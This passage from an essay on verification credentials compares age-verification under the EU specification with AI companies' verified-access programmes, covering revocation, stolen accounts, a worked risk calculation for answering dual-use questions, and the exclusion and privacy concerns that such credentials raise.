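| Proof of being over 18 | Date of birth | It can't, though someone else may use it |
| Account classed as under 13 | Age at the time | The child grows up, on a date known in advance |
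| Emblem on an ambulance | Who runs it and for what purpose | Soldiers load it with weapons |
| Verified access to an AI model | Identity, employer, line of work | The person changes jobs or turns malicious |

The version of the EU specification that preceded the August revision didn't support revocation, because it would have added complexity and slowed adoption. The omission matters less for age credentials, since revocation would only help against lost, stolen or wrongly issued ones, and an issuer can limit those by letting credentials expire after a few months. Omitting revocation would be reckless for ambulances, because a vehicle can carry patients in the morning and ammunition in the afternoon under the same valid signature. An observer who sees the ammunition being loaded has better evidence of the vehicle's status than the register provides.

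AI companies are issuing credentials for the least stable status. OpenAI, like Anthropic, offers verified access. In February 2026 it opened Trusted Access for Cyber, in which security professionals verify their identity and companies can apply on behalf of whole teams. Earlier, when it released GPT-5, it described a programme for vetted institutions in biodefence and the life sciences. These checks are well suited to dual-use questions because they replace an unverifiable claim ("I'm a penetration tester") with something that a company can look up.

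Frequent renewal catches some changes in employment. Suppose a company verifies 1,000 researchers and ten of them leave the relevant job each year. If it rechecks everyone annually, about five credentials will be out of date at any time, on average. With monthly checks, the average falls below one. But an employer's letter can only confirm that someone holds a job. It can't show what they intend to do. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army laboratory microbiologist with valid credentials and authorised access to the bacteria, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. He died before any trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax came from.

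Stolen accounts may be a bigger problem than vetted users who misuse their own access. Suppose a malicious asker would do 10,000 times as much damage with the answer to a question as an honest asker would gain from it. By the formula in the previous section, a model should answer only if fewer than about one asker in 10,000 means harm. If the rate is one in 1,000 among the public and one in 100,000 among vetted researchers, the model should refuse the public and answer the researchers. But if thieves get into one in 1,000 of the verified accounts and ask the question as often as the owners do, the rate among verified users rises to about one in 1,000, and the model should no longer answer them. However carefully the company vetted the researchers, it also has to keep other people out of their accounts and monitor the requests made from them.

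### Who is left out, and who gains power

Credentials shift errors onto people who can't get them. Creatives Unite's *The Commission Releases The Second Version of The Digital Age Verification Blueprint* summarises the EFF's worry about refugees, homeless people and others without official documents. The asylum seekers whose ages British officials guess at are in this position, since no issuer can vouch for an unrecorded birth date. The EU specification allows enrolment in person, which helps people who have a paper document but no electronic one. If 1 percent of the EU's 450 million people still couldn't enrol, 4.5 million would be excluded. Some sites may offer them an error-prone face scan instead, and teenagers who want to avoid the credential will choose the scan too.

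The phone is another barrier. Because passport data stays on the user's device, the issuer has to trust the app that read it, and the obvious way to check that the app is authentic is to ask Google or Apple. *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration*, a post on the project's public discussion page, objects to this. The alternative is to send the passport data to the issuer, which would protect against copied apps but reduce users' privacy.

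How much privacy the app provides is disputed. The EFF warns that an issuer could track every use of a credential, and that a government could press the issuer to cut someone off from online services. Iain Corby, who runs the trade association for age-verification companies, replied that a properly designed system keeps the issuer from learning where anyone presents a proof. His industry has a commercial interest in the matter, but he is right about the design, since the phone need not contact the issuer when the user visits a site. However, the EFF was partly describing a version of the app in which that protection wasn't switched on, and a user would find it hard to tell from the screen which version she had.

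The EFF's concern that people will be cut off is harder to answer with cryptography. An authority that can revoke a stolen credential can also revoke a dissident's, or refuse to renew it if credentials expire every few months. Celi, Den Hartog and Haddadi warn about such new control points, as well as about exclusion, in *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification*. Having several independent issuers would reduce the danger, though a teenager or an impostor could then apply to the most careless one. AI companies have a similar power over research. A biologist at a famous institute will probably pass a company's vetting more easily than an equally honest one who works alone, and by rejecting the latter, the company in effect decides who counts as a biologist.

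Convenient proofs may also lead to more demands for proof. Websites had a reason to avoid checking age when it meant handling passport scans. Educated Guesswork suggests that once a check takes one tap, people may have to do it more and more often. Moore predicts that when anonymous checks fail to keep children out, lawmakers will require people to prove who they are. Governments might instead decide to put up with some failures. But he is right that anonymity conflicts with enforcement, because attaching a name to each proof would discourage lending. A mother could still scan the code for her son, though she might hesitate if the account would then be in her name.
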